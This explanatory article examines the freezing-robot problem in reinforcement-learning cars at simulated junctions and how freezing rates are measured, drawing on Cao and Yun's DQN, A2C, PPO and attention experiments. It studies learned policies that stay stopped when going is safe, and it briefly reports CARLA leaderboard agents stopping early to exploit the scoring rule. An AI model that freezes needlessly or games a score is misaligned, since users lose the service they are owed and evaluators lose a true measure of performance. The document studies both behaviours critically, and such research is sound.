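# The freezing-robot problem in reinforcement-learning autonomous driving: why agents learn to stop and how it is measured

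## What freezing means for a car that learns to drive

In autonomous driving, the freezing-robot problem occurs when a car stays stopped or crawls even though it could safely go. Researchers see it in cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program uses trial and error to improve its numerical score. The problem is especially clear at junctions without traffic lights.

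*Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) shows one such car in a simulation. It approaches a two-lane roundabout with 13 seconds to reach the second exit. Other cars are circling, so at first it has good reason to wait. Then entry looks safe, but the car stays more or less where it is, even as the roundabout empties completely. It finally moves forward before its time is up, and the attempt ends there. There was no collision, so the drive would count as good if it were judged only by crashes.

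### Yielding, caution, freezing and blockage

A car stopped at a junction may be behaving correctly. Traffic already in a roundabout usually has right of way, so a car that waits because the next gap is too short is yielding. This wait is justified only until the conflict with that traffic ends.

An overcautious car passes up gaps that an ordinary driver would take, but it does eventually cross. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade a vehicle's behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive through assertive, normal and conservative to ultra-conservative. Freezing is more extreme than ordinary caution, because the car lets one safe opportunity after another go by until the attempt is over or somebody intervenes.

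The border between the two depends partly on how long anyone is prepared to wait. The car at the roundabout did eventually move, and if it had been allowed a minute, an observer might have called this a very late start. Freezing is the better word because the car stayed still through a safe opening when it had only seconds left.

A blocked car differs from a frozen one because it has no safe way forward. At the simulated intersection that Cao and Yun also used, other cars sometimes crashed into each other and the wreck blocked the path of the ego vehicle (the car under study), which could only wait for time to run out. On a speed trace, this looks identical to freezing, with no movement, collision or arrival. Telling the two apart requires checking the surrounding traffic to see whether the car had a safe move.

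When a real vehicle stops on a public road, outsiders often cannot tell whether it froze. The broader term "stall" covers any unwanted stop by a real vehicle in traffic, whether it comes from freezing or from something unrelated to a learned driving rule.

### Learning to drive from a score

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, here the program that drives the car, and an environment, here the junction and everyone else on it. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and picks an action, such as speeding up. The environment then advances one step and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number.

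At Cao and Yun's roundabout, the car receives a reward of 0.5 for driving at top speed and 1 for reaching its destination. It loses 1 for a collision and 0.05 for each lane change. The car has to learn to drive from these four numbers, without being told how large a gap it needs or that it shouldn't block an empty roundabout.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that the car collects more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) simulate a crossing without traffic lights, where an episode ends when the car gets across, comes within half a metre of another vehicle, or reaches the limit of 80 quarter-second steps, which is called a timeout. An episode can time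 out because the car has frozen for good or because it is stuck behind a wreck.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Most methods shrink later rewards as they add them up:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Xie and Liu set γ to 0.99, and the discount compounds at every step. A reward ten seconds away is 40 steps away, so it counts for about two-thirds as much as the same reward now (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). A reward at the end of the 20 seconds counts for about 0.45 times as much.

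This matters at a junction because any crash usually comes within a couple of seconds of pulling out, while the reward for arriving comes at the end of the trip.

The future is also uncertain, since the same approaching car may turn off or drive straight on. The agent therefore uses the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes. If entering usually succeeds but occasionally ends in a crash, the expected return combines both outcomes into one value, and the agent enters if that value is higher than the value of waiting.

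### DQN, A2C and PPO

Three learning algorithms recur in this research.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each available action, which is the return the car can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on. After training, the car takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm learns by moving its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. It stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it. A second copy of the network, which changes only at intervals, supplies the values for the targets so that they don't shift with every correction. During training, the car sometimes takes a random action to find out what the alternatives lead to.

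A DQN car freezes at an empty roundabout when it estimates a higher return for an action that keeps it there than for accelerating. The estimates may be wrong, or waiting may actually bring the higher return under the rewards the designers chose.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which gives each action a probability. The critic estimates the expected return from the present situation. After a few steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate of the return still to come, then subtracts the critic's original estimate. The result is the advantage. If pulling out went better than expected, training makes it more likely in similar situations, and if it went worse, less likely.

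PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also uses an actor, a critic and advantages, but it limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that one lucky or disastrous batch of episodes can't overturn it. It takes the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

A2C and PPO both learn from experience that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, has produced. DQN can go on reusing old experience. (Cao and Yun's introduction groups A2C with DQN on this point, which is a slip.)

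### The highway-env simulator

Much of the work on freezing uses highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) still used it, with human experts supervising learning cars on its highway, intersection and roundabout. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the simulator's documentation, lists ten driving tasks and describes the intersection as unsignalised (without traffic lights).

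The learning car usually receives a table of vehicle data instead of camera images. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the first row of the standard table describes the ego vehicle, and each row below describes one nearby vehicle. The columns hold position, velocity, optionally heading, and a marker that distinguishes a real vehicle from an empty row. By default, the table leaves out where the other cars are going. It gives the exact position and velocity of a car circling a roundabout, which a real sensor couldn't guarantee, but doesn't directly show whether that car will take the next exit.

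The Farama Foundation's *Actions* lists five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, go faster, go slower, and idle, which means keep the current lane and speed. The agent only sets a target, and built-in controllers handle the throttle and steering. At the intersection, the agent controls only its speed. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* sets the target speeds there at 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second, and its *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env* sets them at 0, 8 and 16 for the roundabout, so the agent can choose to stop in either setting.

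Once the car has stopped, most of its available choices keep it stopped. Idle means staying still, and the simulator treats any unavailable action as idle. "Slower" is unavailable because the car's speed can't go below zero, and the lane changes are unavailable because the approach to the roundabout has a single lane. Four of the five actions therefore leave the car standing at the roundabout entry, and only "faster" gets it moving. At the intersection, two of the three actions leave it standing.

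The other cars do not learn. Their speed follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research that the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* sets out:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d*/d)²]

The constant a sets the scale, v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed it aims for. The first two terms make the car accelerate until it reaches v₀ (the exponent δ is about 4). The last term makes it brake when d, the distance to the vehicle in front, shrinks towards or below the target distance d*. A second rule, MOBIL, handles lane changes. The formula has no term for a car waiting at the side of the road, so a simulated car at the roundabout reacts to a vehicle only once that vehicle is in front of it, while a human driver might slow down to let it in.

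The Farama Foundation's *Roundabout* notes that cars in the original version of this task look for neighbours only on their own segment of road. A circling car there can presumably miss a car that has just entered on the next segment and so react late, which would make entry riskier than the layout suggests. The newer version, which the foundation recommends for new experiments, also checks connected lanes.

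The intersection has explicit priority rules. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.regulation*, the simulator projects every pair of cars forward for about three seconds at constant speed. If their paths overlap, it sets the target speed of the car with lower priority to zero until the conflict clears. The simulator never brakes the learning car this way, so the car has to learn to yield by itself, mostly by crashing. In the standard task, the learning car comes up the minor road and turns left, which gives it the lowest of the four priority levels.

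In the intersection task, new cars keep arriving throughout the episode, so the road may never be empty and the car has to use a gap between vehicles. The standard roundabout task starts with four other cars and adds none, and all four eventually leave. If the episode lasts long enough, a car that waits there will probably see an empty ring, and traffic can't explain why it stays stopped after that.

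### Why these junctions expose the problem

A traffic light mostly determines when a driver can go. Without one, the driver has to judge whether a gap is long enough, which depends on what other people are about to do. *Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues, 2023) counts roundabouts as one type of unsignalised intersection and names unknown driver intentions as the first of the field's two main challenges. According to *ROSA-RL* (2026), a paper on speed control for automated vehicles, a car at a roundabout would need to infer whether each road user will enter, yield, keep circling or leave. A circling car that is about to exit creates a usable gap, but the waiting car can't be certain of it until the other has turned off, and by then the next car may be close.

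A car at a roundabout can always wait instead of entering, and in any single second waiting looks like the safer choice. In the simulator's standard roundabout, the car makes one decision per second for 11 seconds, and a frozen car chooses to wait every time. A car on an open highway has no such place to wait, because it is already moving and has no line to stop behind. Al-Sharman and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that is safe without being overcautious, which is harder than meeting either goal alone, since even a parked car is safe and a reckless one avoids overcaution.

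The term "freezing-robot problem" comes from robots moving among pedestrians and predates its use for cars that learn to drive. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how overly cautious safety algorithms can leave a robot making little or no progress.

In a car that learns to drive, at least four parts of the system could cause freezing. Its predictions of other road users may be so broad that no path through the junction counts as safe. Its rewards may favour waiting over going. Training may settle on standing still before the car has crossed often enough to learn that crossing is worthwhile. The car may also have a safety constraint, separate from the reward, that limits danger too strictly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a constraint at intersections, correcting any action whose estimated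 risk exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, stopping could be the only action allowed. A car may freeze for more than one of these reasons.

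## How a freezing rate is defined and recorded

Researchers usually count frozen cars by elimination. They run a trained policy through many episodes with a time limit, label the episodes that end in a collision and the ones that end in arrival, and put everything else down to freezing. Cao and Yun write this as

freezing rate = 100% − collision rate − success rate

and Leng and colleagues use the same formula for what they call the frozen rate. In words, Cao and Yun describe the quantity as the share of episodes in which the car freezes or moves extremely slowly, but the formula has no speed in it. It gives the share of trips that neither crashed nor finished, and freezing is only one way for that to happen.

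### From test drives to a percentage

Cao and Yun trained each method five times, for 60,000 episodes each time. They then tested each trained network in 20 trials of 100 episodes, or 10,000 test episodes per method at each junction. For every trial, they recorded how often the ego vehicle collided and how often it reached its destination in time. The freezing rate is the share of episodes with neither outcome, so a trial with 20 collisions and 50 arrivals has a freezing rate of 30%. The published figure is the average over all 100 trials.

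Measuring a freezing rate reliably requires both repeated test episodes and repeated training runs. If a policy fails to finish half its trips on average, the rate measured over 100 episodes will typically be off by about 5 percentage points by chance. More episodes reduce this error, but only retraining the network can show whether the same training would produce the same behavior again.

Leng and colleagues also trained each algorithm five times and tested it on 500 episodes each of turning left, going straight and turning right. A frozen rate of 1% for one of these maneuvers therefore means that the car froze in five episodes.

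### Why the collision rate isn't enough

A car that never enters the junction can hardly crash in it. Suppose a policy crashes in 20% of the episodes in which it actually goes. If it always goes, its collision rate is 20%. If it freezes half the time, its collision rate drops to 10%, although it judges gaps exactly as badly as before. With f for the share of frozen episodes and q for the share of crashes among the rest,

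collision rate = (1 − f) × q

so the rate can fall because q fell, which is better driving, or because f rose. Dividing the collision rate by 1 − f recovers q. This can change which policy looks safer: at Cao and Yun's roundabout, DQN crashed in fewer episodes than PPO, but in a larger share of the episodes it didn't freeze in. Even q needs some care, since a car may freeze mainly in the heaviest traffic and so leave itself the easier crossings.

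A freeze lowers the success rate by the same amount as a crash, so a reader who sees only "95% success" can't tell which happened in the other 5%.

The organisers of a public driving competition have seen that a stopped car can score well. CARLA is a three-dimensional driving simulator with a leaderboard on which teams compare their driving software. CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard*, the scoring page of a competition built on the simulator, defines a route's score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. If each infraction multiplies the penalty factor by 0.6, a car that finishes the route with four infractions scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13. If the same car stops permanently at the halfway point, after two infractions, it scores 50 × 0.6², or 18.

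CARLA found this kind of early stopping on its own leaderboard, where the aim had become to find the best moment to stop. It replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one to remove the advantage. Those cars stopped because it raised their scores, so this is more a problem of scoring tactics than of freezing, although a car that froze by accident at the right moment would have gained the same advantage.

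### What the remainder contains

The clearest case of freezing is a car that stops on the approach and never sets off again, although the way is open. No car in these tasks begins at rest, so it must first brake. In the Farama Foundation's current highway-env code, the ego vehicle starts at 10 metres per second at the intersection and 8 metres per second at the roundabout.

A car that yields correctly can also be labeled frozen. At the intersection, the simulator tries to add another vehicle after every step, with a 60% chance each time, and the ego vehicle may not get a usable gap before its time runs out. If it doesn't, the episode counts as frozen even though waiting was right.

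Cao and Yun deliberately include slow cars in the remainder. They regard a car that exceeds the time limit as unacceptably slow, as it would be on a real road. That's a reasonable standard for a driving test, but it means that a car that crosses at a steady crawl is counted the same as one that stands still at an empty junction.

Counting an episode as freezing is harder to justify when other cars' wrecks block the way. The Farama Foundation's code mostly removes vehicles only as they near the end of an exit road, so a wreck in the middle of the junction stays there until time runs out. Cao and Yun acknowledge that their freezing rate includes such episodes. They also noticed that their ordinary DQN car drove into the wrecks, while a version with attention (a component that weighs the surrounding vehicles) stopped behind them, which is better behaviour but produces a higher freezing rate.

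*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* has the same problem at the same intersection, where blocked roads prevent even an expert from completing every trip. The paper gives no freezing rate, but we can calculate the share of trips that were neither completed nor terminated for a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. With HG-DAgger, an established method of learning from a human who takes over when the car errs, the car completed 52.0% of its trips and had 44.9% terminated for those reasons, which leaves 3.1%. With the paper's new method, it completed 51.3% and had 39.9% terminated, which leaves 8.8%.

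The new method prevented some terminations, but on average those trips were left unfinished rather than completed. The cars may have been waiting sensibly behind a wreck, or they may have frozen, and we can't tell which from the two published rates. The standard deviations are 3 to 5 percentage points, so the shift itself is uncertain.

A freezing rate also depends on how a study records failures that have no label of their own, such as leaving the road. Leng and colleagues count leaving the drivable area as a collision, which keeps it out of their frozen rate. In the simulator's standard intersection task, leaving the road doesn't end the episode, so a car can stay off the road until time runs out. This probably made little difference to Cao and Yun, because built-in controllers do the steering in their tasks, but it matters a great deal when the policy does the steering.

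Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) tested a PPO policy of that kind in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*. When they moved it from an intersection to a highway merge without retraining, it drove off the road in all 3,000 episodes, usually within the first few steps. It had no collisions and no successes, so the residual formula would give it a freezing rate of 100%.

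The formula still has advantages. The three rates always add up to 100%, researchers don't have to agree on how slow is too slow, and readers can apply it to papers that never mention freezing. A freezing rate of zero rules out all these cases at once. A high rate is a reason to examine the episodes.

### What the time limit does

If a car waits 10 seconds for a gap and then takes 9 seconds to drive through the junction, its trip lasts 19 seconds. That trip would count as frozen under Cao and Yun's 13-second limit, but as a success under Xie and Liu's 20-second limit or the 25-second limit used by Leng and colleagues.

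The freezing rate depends on how much time the limit leaves for waiting, beyond the driving itself. A trip with 9 seconds of driving leaves 4 seconds for waiting under the 13-second limit and 16 seconds under the 25-second limit. The stricter test therefore counts many more cars as frozen when they were only waiting, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

For a given policy in given traffic, a longer time limit can only shrink the share of unfinished episodes, because an episode that has ended stays ended. Some of the late cars arrive and others crash because they spend longer in traffic, while permanently frozen cars stay where they are. If researchers plotted the share of unfinished episodes against time, the curve would fall while late cars were still getting through, then flatten out at the share that is permanently stuck, whether frozen or blocked. A published freezing rate is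 one point on that curve, and it could lie on the falling part or the flat part.

This reasoning assumes that the policy's observations don't include the time left, but Rahmani and colleagues trained one whose observations include the fraction of the episode remaining. Such a policy may learn to take a tighter gap as the deadline approaches, in which case changing the time limit changes the driving as well as the freezing count.

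Even the length of a time limit can be unclear. Leng and colleagues set a maximum of 125 steps, which is 25 seconds at the five decisions per second used in training. They tested at ten decisions per second, where 25 seconds takes 250 steps. They define the frozen rate with a 25-second limit, so that is the natural figure to use. But if the test program kept the 125-step cap, the cars had 12.5 seconds, slightly less than Cao and Yun allowed.

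The simulator's own defaults vary too: the Farama Foundation's newer, adjustable roundabout allows 17 seconds instead of the standard 11.

### How far the car has to drive in 13 seconds

Cao and Yun say that the car starts 60 metres south of the intersection and must drive at least 25 metres beyond the turn. Covering those 85 metres in 13 seconds requires an average speed of 6.5 metres per second, or about 24 km/h. A car that held the standard task's top target speed of 9 metres per second throughout would finish with about 3.5 seconds left.

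The roundabout figures look much worse. The car supposedly starts 125 metres away, drives roughly 50 metres around the circle and must continue for 10 metres past the exit. Covering these 185 metres in 13 seconds takes an average speed of 14 metres per second (51 km/h), at which a real car would be close to losing its grip on a circle with a radius of only 20 to 24 metres. Even at the top target speed of 16 metres per second, the drive would take 11.6 seconds, so a car that yielded for two seconds would miss the deadline. If those distances were right, the freezing rate at this roundabout would mostly result from an impossible deadline.

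The car almost certainly starts about 20 metres from where it joins the roundabout, not 125. In the Farama Foundation's code, 125 metres is the car's position along its approach lane, measured from the far end. The straight part of that lane is 127.5 metres long and begins 170 metres from the centre of the roundabout, so the car starts 45 metres from the centre.

The whole trip is about 80 to 90 metres, at an average speed of 6 to 7 metres per second. A car that held its starting speed of 8 metres per second would take 10 or 11 seconds.

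The 60 metres at the intersection have the same origin. According to the Farama Foundation's code, the car starts on average 65 metres along a 100-metre approach, so it has about 35 metres left. The left turn, which the printed distances leave out, adds about 20 metres, and the exit road adds 25. The total is about 80 metres, close to the printed 85, because the overstated approach and the omitted turn nearly cancel out.

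Cao and Yun may have used a different layout from the current one. Their code repository, *DRL Self Awareness Safety*, includes its own copy of highway-env. They must have added a rule for arrival, because in the current roundabout code only a crash ends an episode before time is up. Still, the number 125 appears in both places, and the simplest explanation is that they mistook a lane position for a distance.

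On that reading, a car could finish either task in time but couldn't wait long. At the roundabout, a driver who stayed at 8 metres per second and lost more than about 3 seconds to yielding would run out of time, though a faster driver could recover some of the loss. The freezing rate there still includes some cars that an ordinary observer would call careful.

### Other ways to count a stopped car

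CARLA's leaderboard has a label for stopped cars that doesn't depend on elimination. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists "agent blocked" among the events that shut down a route, and applies it when an agent takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time. It keeps this apart from a route that takes too long, from a car that strays more than 30 metres off its route, and from a loss of communication with the simulator for 60 seconds. (This is the first version's rule. The current version is 2.1, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.)

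The rule presumably means that the car hasn't moved, since holding the brake is itself an action. Three minutes is nearly 14 times as long as Cao and Yun's episode. A car stuck behind a wreck for three minutes gets the label, even though one that holds up a junction for two minutes and then drives on does not.

A progress measure, such as the completed share of the route in the CARLA RAI Challenge's score, records where the car stopped. This is useful on a long route with many junctions, because a car that freezes at the first junction scores far below one that freezes at the last. It works badly for a single junction. At the simulated intersection, a car that stops at the entry and never crosses has already covered about 35 of its 80 metres, so it would get 44% for progress without doing any of the difficult part.

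An average crossing time can leave out frozen cars if it is computed only from successful tests. *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) computes its average passing time this way and reports a success rate alongside it. In the paper's randomised traffic, a simple rule-based car that brakes hard whenever something is in front of it went straight across in 8.83 seconds on average, compared with 9.20 seconds for the learned car. But the rule-based car succeeded in only 58.3% of its attempts, against 91.9% for the learned one.

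The paper attributes the rule-based cars' poor results to missed cross traffic, which suggests crashes, but the published numbers don't separate crashes from timeouts. The training program evidently distinguished between them, since it gave the learned car a penalty of 350 for a collision and 150 for running out of time.

The average crossing time over successful runs can get worse when fewer cars freeze. If five out of ten cars cross in 7 seconds and the other five never cross, the average is 7 seconds. If the other five then cross in 20 seconds each, the average rises to 13.5 seconds.

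Leng and colleagues report average speed alongside their three rates. Freezing lowers average speed, but only slightly when it is rare. If 98 cars average 8.5 metres per second and two stand still throughout, the average over all 100 is 8.33, a difference a reader could easily attribute to slightly gentler driving.

Counting timeouts directly is better than any of these. Tram, Jansson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning*, end every episode in one of three ways: the car crosses, collides or runs out of time. They report the success rate and a "collision to timeout ratio". (Despite its name, their numbers fit the share of all failures that are collisions.)

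Subtracting the success and collision rates from 100% gives the timeout rate. The paper's best network, which had a memory of recent observations, succeeded in 98% of episodes and collided in 0.85%, so it timed out in 1.15%. A plain DQN succeeded in 87.5% and collided in 1.75%, so it timed out in 10.75%. The abstract compares the two networks by their collision rates, which differ by less than one percentage point, although their timeout rates differ by almost ten. Judging by these numbers, the memory helped mainly by getting the car across in time.

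Rahmani and colleagues instead merged timeouts with off-road departures under "other". They explain that for the PPO policy these were mostly departures, but the results table doesn't show how many cars ran out of time.

| Measure | Exact rule | If a car freezes at the entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual freezing rate (Cao and Yun; Leng and colleagues) | 100% minus collisions minus successes | Rises | Includes late, blocked and unlabelled episodes |
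| Agent blocked (CARLA, version 1.0) | No action for 180 simulated seconds | Applies after three minutes | Misses shorter stops |
| Route completion (CARLA RAI Challenge) | Percentage of the route completed | Stops growing | Gives credit for the approach |
| Average passing time (Liu, Zhang and Zhao) | Mean duration of successful tests | No change | Leaves out every failure |
| Collision to timeout ratio (Tram and colleagues) | Apparently collisions as a share of all failures | Falls | Doesn't explain the timeout |
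| "Other" outcomes (Rahmani and colleagues) | Timeouts plus off-road departures | Rises | Combines stopping with losing the road |

### What a better record would hold

None of these measures distinguishes freezing from yielding, because none shows whether the car could have gone safely. A researcher could find out by recording three more things about every episode that times out.

The easiest measure to record is how long the car stood still. Simulators already track speed. EnvPool, for example, a software library with its own version of highway-env, provides the ego vehicle's speed and whether it has crashed. The record should give the longest single stop as well as the total, because a car that pauses five times for two seconds each behaves differently from one that stops once for ten. It should also state the speed below which the car counts as stopped, say half a metre per second, and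 the distance covered, so that a crawling car isn't mistaken for one driving normally.

Checking whether the path was blocked is nearly as easy. The program tracks which vehicles have crashed and which lanes the ego vehicle still has to use, so it can check at every step whether a wreck lies across them. The time of the blockage also matters, because a car whose path closes in the third second had little chance to get through, while one whose path closes in the eleventh may have missed several earlier openings.

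Finding out whether the car declined a safe gap takes more work. A researcher could copy the simulation at each moment when the car is standing still, make the copied car go, and see whether it gets across. One success could be luck, so the researcher would have to repeat each replay with small changes to the other drivers' behaviour, and decide how many successes, and how wide a margin, make a gap safe.

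A reader can use those entries to distinguish three episodes that now look identical. Suppose the car in each episode stands still for nine of the 13 seconds. The first car has a clear road and lets three safe gaps go by, so it is frozen. The second also has a clear road, but every replay ends in a crash, so it was right to wait. The third has had a wreck in front of it since the fourth second and had no safe gap before that, so it is blocked.

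Human observers can also supply some of this. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the supervisors graded how late they had stepped in, and one of the four grades covers a car that "misses a clear opportunity to complete the task". The same grade also covers a car about to crash, so it would have to be split in two before it could be used to count declined gaps. Human judgments of a clear opportunity may also differ from the simulator's results. For example, a gap that is safe on the road because real drivers slow down for a car entering it could still fail the replay.

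## Experiments at a simulated intersection and roundabout

Researchers described freezing at the simulated intersection before anyone reported it as a percentage. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) created the intersection task and used DQN to train three kinds of neural network on it. One network, whose input was a grid of two-metre squares, learned to avoid collisions by braking on arrival, but it went only once the junction was completely clear. They called this the freezing robot problem, citing long episodes and a low average speed as evidence.

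Cao and Yun measured freezing as a rate. In their simulations, the ego vehicle has to turn left across a priority road at an intersection and take the second exit at a roundabout. They compared DQN, A2C and PPO, then added an attention network to DQN and compared again. Each result comes from five training runs of 60,000 episodes and from 10,000 test episodes.

### DQN, A2C and PPO

The table gives Cao and Yun's test results in percent. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of trips without freezing that ended in a crash.

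| Junction | Method | Collisions | Arrivals | Freezing | Crashes among trips not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | DQN | 14.70 | 33.99 | 51.31 | 30.2 |
| Roundabout | A2C | 7.20 | 46.35 | 46.45 | 13.4 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 20.47 | 74.42 | 5.11 | 21.6 |
| Intersection | DQN | 56.88 | 29.23 | 13.89 | 66.1 |
| Intersection | A2C | 65.51 | 34.49 | 0 | 65.5 |
| Intersection | PPO | 64.45 | 35.54 | 0 | 64.5 |

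At the roundabout, DQN and A2C left about half their trips unfinished. DQN also chose gaps poorly, crashing in 30% of the remaining trips. A2C crashed in only 13% of them, so it drove fairly well once it moved, but it stayed still too often. PPO reached the exit in three-quarters of its trips.

The car filmed waiting while the roundabout emptied was a DQN car from these tests. The video covers one selected episode, so it shows that this kind of freezing happened but not how much of the 51% it accounts for.

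At the intersection, freezing was rarer and crashes were far more common. Only DQN froze, and it also had the lowest collision rate. That advantage disappears in the last column, which excludes frozen trips. All three methods crashed in about two-thirds of the remaining trips.

Such similar numbers suggest that the cars had barely learned to respond to traffic. In the filmed example from the intersection, the DQN car reaches the entry, turns left and hits a car coming from the right. Leurent and Mercat had seen similar behaviour at this intersection with a plain network, which takes in the table of vehicles as one fixed list of numbers. It learned to accelerate for the immediate reward and made little use of the data on other cars, which they called a "risky and blind policy". If A2C and PPO ended up the same way here, their freezing rate was zero only because they never stopped for traffic.

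### How the attention network works

Swapping two cars' rows in the vehicle table changes a plain network's input but not the traffic, so the network has to learn separately what an approaching car means in each row. Leurent and Mercat avoided this with a network that processes every vehicle by the same rule and then computes how much weight to give each one. Cao and Yun used this design and added a layer that keeps the network's internal numbers on a common scale.

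The calculation has five steps:

1. Small networks turn each vehicle's position, velocity and heading into a vector, which is a list of numbers for the later steps to work on.
2. From the ego vehicle's vector, the network computes a query, q. It acts as a description of the kind of vehicle that matters right now.
3. From every vehicle's vector, including the ego vehicle's own, it computes a key, k, and a value, v. The key is there for matching against the query, and the value holds the information to pass on.
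4. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, so that a closer match gives a higher score. It then divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

 wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

5. It multiplies each vehicle's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the scores after the division are 2 for a car approaching from the left, 0 for the ego vehicle and −1 for a car driving away. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the information that reaches the next layer is about the approaching car.

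The network runs two of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. It combines their outputs, adds the result to the ego vehicle's vector and estimates the return of each action from the sum. Training adjusts the queries, keys and values along with the rest of the network to predict the return better, without labels showing which cars are dangerous.

In Leurent and Mercat's experiment, one attention head covered cars from the left and the other covered cars from the front and right. They also show a stopped ego vehicle attending to an approaching car whose direction is still uncertain. As soon as the car's heading shows that it is turning right, its attention weight drops and the ego vehicle starts to accelerate. This illustrates how attention could end an unnecessary wait, but it is only one example.

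Cao and Yun also tried a version that computes a query for every vehicle instead of only for the ego vehicle.

### Opposite effects at the two junctions

In Cao and Yun's tests, attention nearly eliminated freezing at the roundabout but more than doubled it at the intersection. The results are again in percent.

| Junction | Network | Collisions | Arrivals | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | DQN without attention | 14.70 | 33.99 | 51.31 |
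| Roundabout | Attention, ego query only | 12.80 | 83.92 | 3.28 |
| Roundabout | Attention, queries from all vehicles | 12.93 | 80.90 | 6.17 |
| Intersection | DQN without attention | 56.88 | 29.23 | 13.89 |
| Intersection | Attention, ego query only | 14.57 | 52.58 | 32.85 |
| Intersection | Attention, queries from all vehicles | 18.54 | 49.18 | 32.28 |

At the roundabout, the arrival rate rose by almost as much as the freezing rate fell. The collision rate across all trips barely changed, but this understates the improvement because the attention car attempted about twice as many crossings. Among trips in which the car didn't freeze, the share ending in a crash fell from 30% to 13%.

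At the intersection, collisions fell by 42 percentage points, while arrivals rose by 23 points and freezing by 19. Freezing therefore replaced a little under half of the avoided collisions. The car was still driving much better, since the collision rate among trips that didn't freeze fell from 66% to 22%.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the cars without attention mostly stood still at the roundabout but mostly drove into traffic at the intersection. A network that can distinguish dangerous cars from harmless ones should correct both mistakes, making the car go more often at the roundabout and stop more often at the intersection. Since new cars keep arriving at the intersection, part of the 33% may be yielding rather than freezing.

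Attention itself may not account for all of the change. The guide in *DRL Self Awareness Safety*, the study's code repository, uses one software library to compare DQN, A2C and PPO and another to train the attention networks. The second library has its own version of plain DQN, and two versions of the same algorithm can differ in many small settings. The published DQN results are the same to two decimal places whether DQN is compared with A2C and PPO or with the attention networks, so they presumably come from a single set of trained networks. One comparison would then mix libraries. If it is the one with attention, some of the improvement could be due to the software, although Cao and Yun say they kept the training settings the same. They also didn't test the added scaling layer separately.

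The freezing rates measured in testing may also depend on which saved copy of each network was used. At the roundabout, the attention car froze about 15% of the time towards the end of training but 3.28% in testing. The networks without attention also froze less in testing, with DQN falling from about 63% to 51% and A2C from about 73% to 46%. The repository's example command for testing an attention network loads a saved copy labelled "best". If the published tests did the same, they measured each training run at its best point, and a copy saved at an arbitrary moment might freeze more.

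### Confidence and blocked paths

Cao and Yun speculate that attention reduced freezing at the roundabout by making the car "more confident" about moving forward, but they didn't measure confidence.

The videos could have shown how strongly a DQN network's estimates favour going at each moment, by displaying its estimated return for "faster" minus its estimate for "idle". If the explanation is right, this difference should be negative for the plain network at a safe entry and clearly positive for the attention network. The videos instead display the attention weights as lines of varying width between the cars. In the roundabout video, the attention car waits for a vehicle from the left to pass, its attention shifts to traffic from the next entry, and then it goes. That is sensible driving, but the lines only show which cars had high weights, not whether those weights made the car go.

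The filmed frozen car also doesn't fit this explanation well. It was still waiting when the roundabout was empty, and a better view of surrounding traffic shouldn't make much difference when there is hardly any. Attention might have helped the car disregard vehicles that were already driving away, or it might have helped during training by producing more successful entries for the network to learn from. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

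Another experiment gives mixed evidence on whether attention makes the car bolder. *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) compared a driving network without attention to networks with one, two and four attention heads. The attention networks generally spent more time within one second of a collision, so they took more risks. But only the one-head network was consistently faster than the network without attention, and the other two were slightly slower. Greater boldness would fit the result at Cao and Yun's roundabout, but not the one at their intersection, where attention made the car stop more and crash much less.

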